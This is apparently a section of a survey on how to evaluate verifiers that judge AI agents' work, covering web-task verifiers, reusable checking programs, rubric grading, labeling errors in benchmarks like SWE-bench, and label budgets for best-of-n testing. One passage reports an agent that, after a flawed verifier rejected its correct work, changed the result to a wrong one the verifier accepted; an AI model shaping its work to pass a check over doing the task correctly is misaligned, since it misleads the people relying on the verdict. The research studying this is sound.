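| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 24% | 60%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 44% | 28%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 33% | 40%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 57% | 26%, 29% |
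| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 32% | 8%, 31% |

With a newer model, the older verifiers accepted fewer failures but also rejected more successes. Much of the change was therefore that they had become stricter. The last column is a fairer test of the Universal Verifier than the in-house attempts, because its developers had measured their progress on those attempts.

The published figures imply that only about one in six of the 106 attempts succeeded. So more than a third of the attempts the Universal Verifier accepted were failures, even with a false positive rate of 8%.

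The choice of verifier can also change the success rate a benchmark reports. On WebVoyager, the agent Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% with the original verifier and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. But the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful attempts, so its figure is probably too low. If its error rates on the human-labeled attempts also applied here, the true success rate would be about 49% to 55%.

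### Programs that check web tasks

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of verifier, a program that a language model writes once for a task and then reuses. It compares these programs with a language model that investigates each result afresh. Both judged the same 99 failures and 36 successes. The researchers had made most of the failures by altering correct results. The programs accepted 3.5% of the failures and 77.8% of the successes, while the language model accepted 31.7% and 98.6%.

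Which verifier looks better depends on the candidates. With failures and successes weighted equally, the programs were about 87% accurate on these results and the fresh judgments about 83%. On results that agents had produced normally, the programs scored 92% and the fresh judgments 99%. A candidate pool should therefore include both ordinary results and deliberate near misses, with separate scores for each.

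A program can also fail when it is reused with different starting conditions. One task told the agent to leave a garden plot's status unchanged. The plot was marked "Active" when the model wrote one program, which simply required "Active" at the end. When the same task started with the plot marked "Dormant", that program rejected correct results and accepted a wrong one. To catch this, a developer has to change the starting conditions while keeping the instruction and the program fixed.

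### Long lists of criteria

Some tasks have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric listing the criteria that the agent's work should meet. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested four verifiers on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks and 396 criteria from 24 personal-productivity tasks. The table shows how often each verifier's verdict was wrong.

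| Verifier | What it examines | Banking | Personal productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf (the researchers' own) | Files and tools in the agent's environment | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Changes to files and text extracted from them | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Record of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, using its own tools | 18.5% | 19.8% |

Archipelago was close to the best verifier in banking, but its error rate more than doubled in personal productivity. Dücker and colleagues suggest that a snapshot of the files is poor evidence of what the agent's tools did, such as whether the agent sent a message. A developer who chose between Archipelago and AutoRubric by their banking results would have made the wrong choice for personal productivity.

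Errors on single criteria also add up. A typical banking task has 104 criteria, so an error rate of 9.2% means about ten wrong verdicts per task. The banking benchmark has only one attempt per task, so it can't show whether these errors would make a verifier choose the worse of two attempts. Testing that would require several labeled attempts per task.

### Labels cost money and contain errors

Labeling every answer is expensive, especially when each one takes an expert hours to check. But a developer needs all the labels only to measure coverage and single-sample success. Comparing best-of-8 with a majority vote requires labels only for the two chosen answers on problems where they differ. The developer can also reuse the labels to test any later evaluator that scores the same pool.

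Coverage is especially sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose the labels in the example with 100 problems mark 5% of wrong answers as right. A problem with eight wrong answers then has a 34% chance of being counted as covered (1 − 0.95⁸), so measured coverage rises from 80 to about 87. The evaluator's share of the available gain appears to fall from 40% to 33%, although the evaluator hasn't changed.

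Official tests have faults of this kind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified came from the tasks that passed this screening, but a later audit found that the tests for 26 of its 500 tasks still accepted wrong patches. Luo's replay method has the same weakness because it treats the official tests as correct.

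A developer can check the tests before relying on them. The *Veritas* team used an official verdict as a label only after checks such as these:

- The tests accept a known correct solution.
- They accept some candidates and reject others.
- If someone deletes one of the tests, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
- Three runs give the same verdict.
- A person examines every verdict that contradicts what the candidate was designed to show.

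Having a model write the tests is cheaper but introduces other errors. On Terminal-Bench, verifiers written by the *Veritas* system accepted only 45% of the known correct solutions. Some other systems often failed to produce a working verifier. The one whose verdicts agreed best with the official labels gave no verdict on 67 of 189 candidates, and its agreement was nearly at chance level when missing verdicts were counted as errors.

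Human labels have limits too. In banking, two experts agreed on 92% of criteria before a senior reviewer settled the rest. Web tasks are harder to judge. Rosset and colleagues examined 30 attempts that annotators for another benchmark had labeled successful, and judged 8 to be failures by their own standard.

The annotators also changed 17% of their verdicts after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have helped them notice real mistakes, or it may have misled them. Annotators should therefore give a first verdict before they see the evaluator's, and the developer should keep both.

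### Parts that affect each other

Testing the parts separately can miss what happens when an agent reacts to a verifier. Ning and colleagues tested this by saving 44 agent runs partway through and continuing each under different rules. In one version, the agent only received a message telling it to finish the request and preserve completed work. In the others, a verifier decided whether to accept the result, and the agent could try again after a rejection.

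The agents delivered a correct result in 42 of 44 runs with the plain message, 41 with fresh judgments from a language model and 33 with reusable programs. In one case, the agent had correctly assigned two issues to a team, but the program rejected the result because it still referred to an older team with the same name. The agent then moved the issues to the old team, and the program accepted the incorrect result.

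Testing the verifier's accuracy alone would have given a good warning, though it would not have shown that the agent would undo correct work. Ning and colleagues also tested the verifier programs on labeled results from the same starting conditions. When a program made no errors, the agent delivered correct results from both of its saved starting points in 32 of 33 cases, but when the program made an error, it did so in only 1 of 11.

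Developers therefore need both kinds of test. Continuing from the same saved state keeps the agent's earlier work constant, and the plain message shows how much of the improvement comes from giving the agent more time. The verifiers in this experiment sent the agent only a notice that its work was not accepted. A message explaining the problem might have helped the agent more, or misled it more.

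### Larger budgets

A theorem by Dorner and colleagues implies that you can't determine how well best-of-1,000 will perform from a pool of eight answers per problem. The only safe approach is to test with 1,000 answers per problem.

This takes much more generation and scoring, but surprisingly few labels. To measure best-of-1,000 on 100 problems, a developer has to generate and score 100,000 answers but label only the 100 winners. Measuring every smaller budget as well takes a label each time a new answer gets the highest score so far. The n-th answer has a 1 in n chance of doing this, so the expected number of labels per problem is

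1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

That is about 750 labels for all 100 problems, fewer than the 800 needed to label every answer in a pool of eight. The result covers budgets only up to 1,000. Extending the test to 10,000 would require about 2.3 more labels for each problem, and generating and scoring 9,000 more answers for each.
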